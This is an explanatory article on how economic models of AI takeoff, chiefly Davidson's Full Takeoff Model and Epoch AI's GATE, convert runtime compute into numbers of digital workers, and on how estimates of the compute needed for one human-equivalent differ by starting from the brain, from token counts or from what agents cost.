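# Runtime compute as labour in models of AI takeoff

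## Tasks, compute and growth: the background

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) might go from doing some of an economy's tasks to doing all of them, and of how economic output changes along the way. These models treat computing power as a source of labour because chips running trained AI systems do work that people would otherwise do. The modeller converts the stock of chips into a number of extra workers and adds them to the human workforce. Firms can buy chips much faster than a population can grow, so the results depend heavily on this conversion.

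Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff as the time between the date when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the date when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any work that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and also part of a plumber's job, such as making sense of what he sees. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run a copy for everyone whose work the AI would replace. Davidson concedes that the 20% mark is fairly arbitrary. He chose it because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might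 already have transformed the economy. The median takeoff in his simulations lasts about three years, with 10% of runs taking less than 0.8 years and 10% taking more than 12.5.

Those milestones concern what AI could do, but output depends on what firms do with it, and forecasts of output differ widely. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year while automation proceeds. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a model to American data since 1950 and find that automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and only 19% higher by 2060, though they warn that their numbers are preliminary. Yet both models start from the same picture of production.

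### Production as a bundle of tasks

Textbook growth models combine two broad inputs, capital (machines and buildings) and labour. Task models divide production into many separate pieces of work, each of which goes either to people or to machines. The pieces are broad. Jones and Tonetti count "till the soil" as one task whether the farmer uses hand tools, an ox and plough or a tractor steered by satellite.

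Joseph Zeira published an early task-based model of automation in 1998, and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts from it. One unit of labour performs one unit of a task until the task is automated, after which one unit of capital can do the same. In Zeira's simplest setting, more automation means faster growth and a larger share of income for the owners of capital. This fits badly with the twentieth century, when automation continued but American growth and capital's share of income both stayed fairly steady. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that inventors may create new tasks as fast as they automate old ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* offers a different explanation, which the takeoff models also use. It treats tasks as poor substitutes for each other, so the tasks that improve slowly limit how much progress in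 the others can raise output.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input or task replaces another. With two equally important tasks, economists usually write output as

Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task done. When σ is below one, ρ is negative and the tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. When σ equals one, the formula becomes √(X₁X₂).

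Suppose that the two tasks are design and assembly, and that people do 100 units of each, so that output is also 100. AI then takes over design and multiplies the amount done, while assembly stays with people at 100 units. Output becomes:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the design | 100 times the design | Unlimited design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 182 | 198 | 200 |
| 2/3 | 231 | 331 | 400 |
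| 1 | 316 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 433 | 3,025 | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in design raises output by 82%, the next adds 16 units, and all further increases together add only two, because assembly has become the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 2, more design makes up for scarce assembly and output keeps climbing. When the elasticity is below one, automating a fixed set of tasks therefore raises output once to a higher level, which economists call a level effect. Further growth has to come from automating more tasks or doing the remaining ones better.

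In the first row of the table, design's share of all income falls from half to one eleventh when there is ten times as much of it, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that fast-improving sectors such as agriculture tend to shrink as a share of the economy. The same may be happening to computers. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Most of those computers ran ordinary software, so the figures are only indirect evidence of what AI would do.

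In the table, the designers stay idle. If they all move to assembly, that task doubles to 200 units, and the ceiling in the second row rises from 400 to 800. Davidson works through this case because his best guess for ρ is −0.5, an elasticity of two thirds. Automating half of all tasks would at least double GDP, because people could concentrate on the other half while AI kept pace. With unlimited AI, it would multiply GDP by eight. In his general formula, automating a share x of tasks multiplies GDP by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, which is about 1.25 to 2 for a fifth of tasks and 4 to 64 for three quarters. Most of the gain therefore comes late, when few tasks still depend on people.

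Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the same arithmetic to reach the cautious conclusion that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold output back. He points out that people still decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can already do the inversion at enormous speed.

It is uncertain how low the elasticity of substitution between tasks is, partly because most available estimates measure how easily capital in general replaces labour in general. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States on that broader measure, and argues that only an elasticity of about one third or less would block massive increases in output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5 for tasks and suspect that the true figure may be lower. When wages rise, firms can hand whole tasks over to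 machines, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than one task is for another. If they are right, the published estimates are closer to an upper limit than to a central value. In the example without reallocation, lowering the elasticity from two thirds to one half reduces the ceiling on output from 400 to 200, and lowering it to one third reduces the ceiling to 141.

### Measuring compute

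Takeoff models use the FLOP, or floating-point operation, to measure the computing done by the machines that take over these tasks. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a single multiplication. FLOP per second, or per year, measures the speed of a chip or a stock of chips. According to *GATE*, an Nvidia H100, the leading chip for AI training when the paper appeared, cost about $30,000 and performed around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10²² per year.

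*Training compute* is the number of operations developers use, once, to produce a model. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Epoch AI illustrates the scale with the European Union's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". A single H100 running at full speed would need more than 300 years to perform that many operations, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

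*Runtime compute*, or inference compute, is the compute a trained model uses each time it does some work, such as writing a page.

Algorithms improve too, so a FLOP today accomplishes more than a FLOP did five years ago. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Davidson gives the example that one FLOP of training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. The studies behind GATE find that the physical compute needed to train a model to a given score on a benchmark halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, developers' effective training compute would grow by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5 a year even if they bought no new chips.

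Davidson uses this measure to express the difficulty of takeoff as the gap in effective compute between training an AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and training one able to do all of them. His best guess is that the second takes 10,000 times as much as the first, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The length of takeoff then depends on how quickly the effective compute used in the largest training run grows from the first level to the second.

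Effective compute reduces every kind of algorithmic progress to one number, and it leaves out the supply of data, as both Davidson and Epoch AI acknowledge. It also makes the strong assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to build fully capable AI with the ideas of 2020. Anyone who thinks a missing idea stands in the way will find it meaningless to measure the distance to such AI in effective compute. The conversion of chips into workers has a narrower problem, because the halving times come from studies of training, while GATE applies the same efficiency multiplier to the compute that runs models.

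### One cost to train, another to run

Training and running a model differ economically as well as technically. Training is a fixed cost. Once developers have paid it, they can copy the weights onto as many machines as they like, and using one copy doesn't prevent the use of another. Economists call such goods non-rival, and designs and scientific discoveries are other examples. Running the model is a variable cost that recurs with each use.

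A hypothetical model costs $1 billion to train and uses $2 of runtime compute per hour of work. If customers buy 10 million hours, each hour costs $102 on average, nearly all of it for training. At a billion hours the average falls to $3, and at 100 billion hours it falls to $2.01. More use can't bring it below $2 unless chips or algorithms improve.

Unlike a trained AI model, a trained engineer cannot be copied, so every new engineer needs her own education. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. Developers can spread the cost of training over every copy, so they can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person.

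As a first approximation, training determines which tasks AI can do, and runtime compute determines how much of each task it does. Once a suitable model exists, an extra "digital worker" requires only the runtime compute to run it, so the takeoff models calculate the number of AI workers from runtime compute. In practice the distinction is a little less clear, because developers keep updating models after release, and more runtime compute can sometimes let a model solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, much as a chess program plays better when it searches further ahead.

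### When part of labour grows with investment

In ordinary growth models, capital and labour grow for different reasons. People save part of what the economy produces and invest it in machines, so the stock of machines depends on output. Economists call such an input accumulable. The number of workers depends on population, which modellers normally take as given. Aghion and colleagues hold population fixed. Investing more this year will not give a country more thirty-year-old engineers next year, except through immigration.

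Chips that do tasks don't fit this division, because they add to labour but come from investment, as machines do. The human workforce in the takeoff models still grows with population. An economy might start with 100 human workers and enough chips to do the work of one more. If the human workforce grows by 1% a year and the stock of chips doubles every three years, digital workers outnumber human ones after about 21 years, even without any improvement in chips or algorithms. The three-year doubling time is Davidson's guess for worldwide spending on AI computing once investors take AI's potential seriously. Digital workers add to labour only in the tasks that AI can perform, so the elasticity of substitution still governs how much the extra workers are worth.

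There is also a feedback loop in which more digital workers raise output and part of that output pays for more chips. In Davidson's simplest example, GDP starts out roughly proportional to the number of people and ends up roughly proportional to the number of AIs. His full model reserves some tasks for other machinery, so chips alone can never do all the work in the economy. How far the loop can run is disputed.

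These models combine two lines of research. Their treatment of tasks comes from growth theory, from Zeira through Acemoglu and Restrepo to Aghion and colleagues. Their treatment of compute comes from AI forecasting, above all Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much training compute a transformative AI would need. Davidson combined the two in his Full Takeoff Model, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* names both Cotra's framework and the work of Aghion, Jones and Jones as ingredients. Epoch AI, which had programmed Davidson's model, published GATE two years later. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in AI by looking ahead to the returns, whereas Davidson had set the growth of AI spending largely by assumption.

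## How the models turn runtime compute into workers

Modellers convert runtime compute into a number of workers by dividing the runtime compute an economy devotes to a task by the amount needed to do the work of one worker on that task. The amount needed per worker is hard to know, because for most tasks no AI system yet exists whose compute use could be measured.

### The division in GATE

*GATE* arranges all the labour tasks in the economy in a line, from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and gives each task a position i between 0 and 1. A task at position 0.5 is harder for AI than half of all tasks. For each task that AI can do, the number of digital workers is

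N_i = C_I,i / R_i.

C_I,i is the runtime compute that the economy allocates to task i in a year. R_i is the runtime requirement, the compute that one digital worker uses on that task in a year. Both are in effective FLOP, with the algorithms of early 2025 as the baseline. If a task needs 10²⁰ FLOP a year per worker and receives 10²⁶, it has a million digital workers. Doubling either the number of chips or the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the number of workers.

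A digital worker is a unit of work and doesn't correspond to one program or chip. With GATE's default values, a single H100 chip running at full speed for a year would supply 30 million digital workers on the easiest task, while one digital worker on the hardest task would need about 33 of these chips.

The model then adds digital workers to human ones. If X_i is the amount of task i that gets done and L_i is the number of people doing it, then

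X_i = L_i + N_i for tasks that AI can do, and X_i = L_i for the rest.

Because this is simple addition, a digital worker is a perfect substitute for a person within a task. Ten people and 90 digital workers get as much done as 100 people. Between tasks the opposite holds. GATE combines the tasks with the many-task version of the formula for complements,

X = (∫₀¹ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ),

and sets ρ to −0.65 by default, which means an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61. Output then depends on this bundle of tasks and on ordinary capital K: Y = A × X^0.65 × K^0.35, where A is a productivity constant. Users can also add a factor in fixed supply, such as land, but the default leaves it out.

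In GATE, an imaginary planner runs the economy and decides how much compute each automated task gets. If people have left these tasks to AI, the planner gets the most output by making the number of digital workers on each task proportional to R_i^(−0.61), where R_i is the compute needed to run one worker on task i. A task that needs ten times as much compute per worker as another therefore gets about a quarter as many workers, but two and a half times as much compute in total. If the planner put all the compute into the tasks that need less per worker, the other tasks would become bottlenecks.

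### What one digital worker requires

The runtime requirement in GATE has two parts:

R_i = max(1, f⁻¹(i)/C_T)^m × 10^(γ₀ + γ₁i).

The second part, 10^(γ₀ + γ₁i), is the minimum compute needed to run one digital worker, which applies when developers have trained a large enough model for the task. By default γ₀ is 15 and γ₁ is 9, so one digital worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. Epoch AI based the lower figure on early software for reading printed characters and the upper one on an estimate of the computing done by the human brain. The requirement grows about eightfold with each tenth of the way from the easiest task to the hardest.

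The first part is a penalty for using a model that is too small. C_T is the largest training run so far. The function f gives the share of tasks that AI can do after a given amount of training, and its inverse, f⁻¹(i), gives the amount of training that task i requires. If the largest run exceeds this amount, the ratio f⁻¹(i)/C_T is below one, so the formula replaces it with one and there is no penalty. If the largest run falls short, AI may still be able to do the task by working on it longer, for instance by generating many answers and picking the best. The runtime compute needed then rises with the ratio raised to the power m, the tradeoff slope.

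GATE sets m to 2. If a task requires ten times as much training compute as the largest training run has used, running it takes 10² = 100 times its minimum runtime compute, so the same chips supply a hundredth as many workers.

GATE starts with 10²⁸ effective FLOP a year of runtime compute. The table shows how many digital workers this would supply if all of it went to a single task.

| Position of the task | Minimum FLOP per worker per year | Digital workers at minimum cost | Digital workers if the task needs ten times the largest training run |
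|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 10¹⁵ | 10 trillion | no penalty |
| 0.25 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 56 billion | 560 million |
| 0.5 | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 320 million | 3.2 million |
| 0.75 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 1.8 million | 18,000 |
| 1 (hardest) | 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 100 |

The easiest task never incurs the penalty because AI can already do the first tenth of the line when the simulation begins. The lower rows are hypothetical, since no existing model could do those tasks at all, but they show how strongly the size of the AI workforce depends on the kind of work. The chips that would match 10 trillion people at reading characters would match only a small town's workforce on the hardest task.

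GATE also limits how far extra runtime compute can make up for too little training. By default, the penalty can rise to at most 100,000. With m equal to 2, AI can then do tasks that require up to 316 times the compute of the largest training run (roughly the square root of 100,000). AI can't do harder tasks until a larger model is trained.

### From training compute to the share of tasks

The function f determines what share of tasks is available to digital workers at each level of training compute. In *GATE*, f stays at 10% until training compute reaches a threshold, which is roughly 4 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP by default. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100% at about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP, so each tenfold increase in this range adds about 15% of all tasks.

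The largest training run at the start is 5 × 10²⁵. Even if developers use the most runtime compute permitted, this run is equivalent to one only 316 times as large, or 1.6 × 10²⁸. By these numbers, the largest run has to grow more than 200-fold before AI can take on a new task. Until then, extra runtime compute only adds digital workers to tasks that already have them.

At the other end of the line, a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP would be enough for the hardest task, because extra runtime compute could make up for a 316-fold shortfall in training compute. But each digital worker on that task would then need 100,000 times the minimum runtime compute, or 10²⁹ FLOP a year, which is ten times the world's total at GATE's starting date. The share of automated tasks includes every task AI could do, however few digital workers an economy could run on it, so full automation in this sense can come well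 before AI does most of the work.

### Why trillions of workers add so little at first

Under GATE's default values, the planner has about 3.7 trillion digital workers from the first day if it spreads 10²⁸ FLOP over the easiest tenth of tasks as described above. That is roughly a thousand for each of the 3.6 billion people in the model's labour force.

The digital workers make little difference to output. There are so many that they can do a practically unlimited amount of the first tenth of tasks, and another trillion on the same tasks would add almost nothing. If everyone who used to do those tasks moves to the other nine tenths, the bundle of tasks grows by 31%. Tasks have an exponent of only 0.65 in the production function and the stock of ordinary capital hasn't changed, so output is about 19% higher than in an economy where people do everything.

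This gain is also part of the starting point. Epoch AI sets the productivity constant so that the simulation begins with the actual output of the world economy, about $110 trillion a year. It chose to start with machines doing 10% of all tasks partly because GATE's equations then reproduce the share of world output spent on computing, which had reached about 0.1% by the 2000s. Much of the initial digital workforce therefore does work that computers have done for decades.

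In GATE, nearly all the digital workers are assigned to tasks where more work has almost no value, and growth depends on how quickly larger training runs open up new tasks to them. Their total number is therefore misleading if read as a population, because a country whose workforce grew a thousandfold could put the newcomers to work anywhere.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model makes the same conversion, but the workers do more kinds of work. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research, which leads to better chips, and one for software research, which leads to more efficient algorithms. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and has its own productivity and level of automation.

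At each time step, the model calculates the size of the largest training run and determines which tasks AI can do. It divides the available capital, people and compute among the three activities and calculates what they produce. Better chips, better algorithms and higher output then determine how much effective compute is available at the next step.

The endpoint is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess is that, with the algorithms of 2020, training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP and training AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks would take 10³² FLOP. He interpolates between these two points to find the requirement for any other share, as he explains in *What a Compute Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff*, a shorter account of the same work.

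Davidson's runtime requirement for one AGI is 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, again with 2020 algorithms. Over a year, the unit GATE uses, that comes to 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GATE's figure for the hardest task. The real difference is larger, because GATE's figure is based on 2025 algorithms. Davidson assumes that algorithms for training AGI double in efficiency every two and a half years, which makes them four times as efficient by 2025. If the same gain applies to running a model, his requirement falls to 8 × 10²² FLOP a year with 2025 algorithms, about a thirteenth of GATE's.

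The two models also differ in what a digital worker can do. GATE puts physical and mental tasks on a single scale, so with enough training compute its digital workers take over plumbing as well as accounting, and it doesn't model robots separately. Epoch AI acknowledges that the distinction between physical and mental work probably matters, since AI has made slower progress in the physical world. In Davidson's model, AI systems do only cognitive tasks and some tasks are reserved for machinery, which limits what even an unlimited number of AGIs could achieve. His "wild guess" is that, with the same stock of machinery, GDP would rise about sixfold and hardware research would speed up about a hundredfold. In software research, the limit comes from physical compute instead of machinery, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

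Davidson's digital workers can also design chips and algorithms, which shortens takeoff. With his best-guess inputs, the simulation takes about 12 years to get from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks if human investment alone drives progress, and about 5 years if AI also contributes.

Digital workers in *GATE* don't do research. Progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much money the planner spends on research, and the productivity constant A never rises. More digital workers speed up AI development only by making the economy richer, so it can afford more chips and research. Epoch AI concedes that leaving out AI's effect on research in general may make the model too conservative. It kept productivity fixed partly because, if AI could raise productivity throughout the economy, growth would become infinite under many settings and the planner's problem would be very hard to solve.

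### Where the trillions come from

Davidson calculates that by the time developers have trained the first AGI, the world will have enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies. This number follows largely from the training and runtime requirements. Ten trillion copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would use about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP in a year, only about three times what the training run used. A world with enough chips for such a training run, while still using most of them for other things, also has enough to run a very large number of copies.

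A simple ratio shows the connection. If developers took the compute of the training run and spent it on running the finished model for a year, they would get

training requirement ÷ yearly runtime requirement

digital workers. With Davidson's numbers this is 10³⁶ ÷ (3.2 × 10²³), or about 3.2 trillion. With GATE's numbers for the hardest task it is 3.2 × 10³⁶ ÷ 10²⁴, which is also 3.2 trillion. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both models take their training requirement from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report. If that estimate is far too high, both workforces are far too large.

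Davidson also ran his simulations with much lower training requirements, centred on 10³¹ FLOP. If the runtime requirement stayed the same, the ratio would give only 32 million workers, and at 10²⁸ FLOP it would give 32,000. Davidson warns that if AGI needed less than 10²⁸ FLOP, there might not be enough copies to speed up research significantly. Lower training requirements would bring AGI sooner but with a much smaller initial workforce. The workforce would shrink less if, as one would expect, a model that takes less compute to train also takes less to run.

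The runtime requirement has less effect on the length of takeoff than on what happens afterwards. Davidson's milestones require enough copies to replace people, so a shortage of runtime compute could delay them, but he finds that it rarely does. When he varied each input in turn, the training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed. The runtime requirement was not among the seven inputs he ranked as most important, though the limit on how far runtime compute can substitute for training compute ranked seventh. He expects that abundant runtime compute could let developers reach full automation with a training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller, and including this possibility makes his best-guess date for AGI about five years earlier.

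Output is more sensitive to the runtime requirement. At the end of Davidson's simplest example, where GDP is proportional to the number of AIs, a requirement ten times as high would cut output to a tenth. The effect is smaller in the full model because some tasks are reserved for machinery, so extra AIs are worth less when machines are scarce.

### Automation without a runtime requirement

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh take a more abstract approach in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They too divide work into tasks ordered by complexity, and machines can do every task below a frontier that rises as technology advances. Epoch AI describes its automation rule in *GATE* as similar to theirs. All three models assume that AI trained with more compute can do more complex tasks.

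Korinek and Suh mainly study wages, which they can model without counting digital workers. Capital can replace labour on any task below the automation frontier, and the simple version of their model has no equivalent of GATE's range of nine orders of magnitude between the workers that need the least and the most runtime compute. Wages depend on a race between automation, which pushes people into fewer tasks, and investment, which gives the economy more capital to combine with their work. If automation moves too fast, wages can fall even before machines can do every task.

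Wages may rise forever if there is always a large enough supply of more complex work that only people can do, but they collapse if human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it. In both GATE and the Full Takeoff Model, the range of tasks is limited, since a finite amount of training compute is enough for AI to do every task it will ever be able to do. Neither model allows new tasks to appear along the way, so both assume that people will run out of work and can't be used to argue that they will.

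GATE doesn't determine wages either, because its planner allocates resources directly and the model has no market prices. It does add to Korinek and Suh's account a gap between when AI can first do a task and when it does most of it. Even after the penalty has shrunk to a factor of a thousand, one digital worker may need a trillion times as much compute on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, so people could remain cheaper on the hardest tasks for some time.

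### How much the numbers can bear

In Epoch AI's ranges, the easiest task could require 100 times less or more compute than the default, and the hardest task could require 7 to 11 orders of magnitude more than the easiest. Together, these ranges put the hardest task between 10²⁰ and 10²⁸ FLOP a year. The runtime compute available at the start would then supply 100 million digital workers at the low end of that requirement and one at the high end.

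Epoch AI says in its guide to the online version of GATE that the model's results are not Epoch's forecasts. They show what would follow if the inputs were right, and Epoch considers them more useful for understanding the general pattern of automation than for predicting numbers. The conversion of compute into workers supports this view. Digital workers fill the easy tasks first across the whole range of inputs, because of the shape of the equations, but their number on any hard task could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either direction.

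Some of the starting values in *GATE* are also out of date. The figure of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run is an estimate for Gemini Ultra, a Google model from 2023. By *GATE*'s rule of thumb, training runs grow 100,000-fold in a decade. At that pace, the largest run would have grown about sevenfold between the start of 2025 and October 2026, to nearly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The starting figure of 10²⁸ FLOP a year for runtime compute has probably gone out of date even faster. Epoch AI took estimates of the total capacity of the world's AI chips and divided them by ten, since no one could devote all of that capacity to AI. The model also starts with $200 billion a year of spending on compute, based on what the major AI companies spent in 2024. At GATE's price of 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar, this would buy 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year of new capacity. Even after the same division by ten, a year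 of purchases would add twice the starting amount, though supply bottlenecks and the cost of data centres would reduce this.

These corrections affect runtime compute and training differently. More runtime compute raises the number of digital workers on every automated task in the same proportion. A larger training run does not help with tasks that AI already does at minimum cost. Even if GATE's largest training run were seven times larger, it would still be about 30 times too small to automate the first new task.

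## How much compute one human-equivalent needs

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both need a figure for the compute used by an AI that can do the hardest work people do. No such AI exists, so both use estimates of how much computing the human brain does. Firms now use AI systems for real work, such as programming, which allows two other ways to get a figure. One is to count the operations a system performs on a job that takes a person an hour. The other is to calculate how many chips could be rented for what the job costs. The results differ by a factor of thousands.

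The Nvidia H100, with a nominal speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, is a convenient unit for comparing estimates, though chips rarely reach their nominal speed.

### Starting from the brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate what computing speed would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

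Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates that model the brain's mechanisms. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce what matters about each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

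Other methods serve mainly as checks. One takes the compute used by artificial systems that can do part of the work of the retina and the visual cortex, and scales it up to the size of the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less, because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does and the retina may not be typical of the brain. Physics also suggests an upper limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain has a limited supply. He doubts that the requirement exceeds this limit but doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

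Carlsmith's central estimate equals the nominal speed of one H100, and his plausible range runs from a hundredth of a chip to 100 chips. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report drew on his analysis but used a central figure of about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times his, to allow for artificial systems being less efficient than brains. Davidson uses the same figure as Cotra for one AGI, and GATE's figure for the hardest task works out at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

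Cotra needed an estimate of the compute required to run an AI mainly to help estimate the compute required to train one, since larger models take more training. The takeoff models therefore use the brain estimate twice, and an error in it would affect both the date when full automation becomes possible and the number of workers available on that date.

The method's weakness is that it estimates how much compute would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create, rather than how much a task requires. A pocket calculator has a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power but does long division better than any accountant. Much of the brain handles vision and movement, which a digital accountant could do without. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has all the memory and communication speed it needs, and he warns that one can't tell from his numbers alone which actual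 machines could match a person.

### Starting from tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Parameters are the weights set during training, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token.

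A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If it writes 35 tokens a second, or about a million in an eight-hour day, it performs 7 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which is 0.7% of an H100's nominal speed. One chip could then run about 140 digital workers, compared with one on Carlsmith's central estimate.

The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses two methods. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to around 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second counts the tokens an AI uses on a task that takes a person a known time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on such tasks, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which would be 800,000 to 8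 million over eight hours.

The highest of these figures is more than 30 times the lowest, and the right one depends on the work. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking would amount to. GPT-5's size is also uncertain, and Epoch AI guesses that it has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. Each worker would need less than a thousandth of an H100 using the lowest values for both size and tokens, and about a sixth using the highest.

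### What the simple count leaves out

An AI agent reads more tokens than it writes. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, and each step builds on the earlier instructions, files and results. In the coding agents studied in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), only about 3% of tokens were output, 3 to 7% were fresh input, and the remaining 90 to 94% were cached input, which is text the model had processed at an earlier step and whose intermediate results the provider had stored.

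Fresh input takes about as much arithmetic per token as output does, so including it doubles or triples the count. Cached input needs much less arithmetic, but the stored results occupy memory, and the chip has to reread them for each new token it writes. At the list prices of the model Kimi K3, cached input accounted for 27 to 38% of spending and output for only about half. Long jobs with many steps are now the main use of AI chips. They dominate the traffic that AI providers handle, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

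A large model also cannot run on 0.7% of a chip. At one byte per parameter, 100 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and many models have several times as many inactive parameters as active ones. Providers spread a model over many chips and serve many customers at once, so that each time the chips read the weights from memory, they can produce a token for every customer. The 0.7% is a share of a busy system, and a customer using that system alone would occupy all of it.

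Tests of real hardware include these overheads. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has built a benchmark that replays recorded coding jobs and measures how many agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports results from Nvidia in the same unit. An H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, could serve 1.4 agents, while a GB300, which is one generation newer, could serve 57.5.

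On the older chip, each agent therefore took up 0.7 of an H200, or 100 times the share in the simple count. The comparison is loose, because the test used a different model from the hypothetical one and its agents may work faster than a person. The difference between the two chips is more informative. The GB300 served 41 times as many agents, although it does arithmetic only several times as fast. Nvidia has an interest in making its new product look good, but Epoch AI found a similar pattern across the industry, reporting in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing speed had grown 2.6-fold. A takeoff model that measures chips only in FLOP would have missed much of the growth in its digital workforce.

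Epoch AI makes a more realistic estimate by starting from OpenAI's own stock of chips. It estimates that in 2025 OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s. It assumes that the chips achieved only 5 to 30% of their top speed, which left about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. As a check, it also estimates usage directly, counting about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each and adding 25% for business customers, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day.

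Epoch AI combines these estimates with the two figures for a day's work and arrives at about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that AI can already do. The central figure implies that each worker needs 0.07 of an H100 running day and night, or about 0.2 of one running only for an eight-hour workday.

Epoch AI compares this with the brain method, which would give OpenAI about 100,000 workers at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, and describes the difference as about 500-fold. Its own rounded figures give a factor of 70. Part of that gap arises because the calculation assumes the artificial brains run 24 hours a day and the token-based workers only eight. If both work eight hours, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, and the difference falls to a factor of 20.

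### Starting from what agents cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates an hourly wage for AI agents. He uses a 2025 METR chart that shows the length of task various agents could complete with a 50% success rate at different levels of spending on tokens. Task length is the time a person would take. Ord divides the cost of a task by its length, so an agent that spends $20 on a two-hour task costs $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

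Each agent has what Ord calls a sweet spot, the task length at which its hourly cost is lowest. There, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 cost about 40 cents an hour, and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. The human engineers in the chart cost $120. Beyond the sweet spot, agents cost more per hour as tasks get longer. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour near the limit of its abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. At these prices, the agents fail half the time. Ord suspects that the OpenAI figures are several times too high, because METR had estimated them from the prices of an older model.

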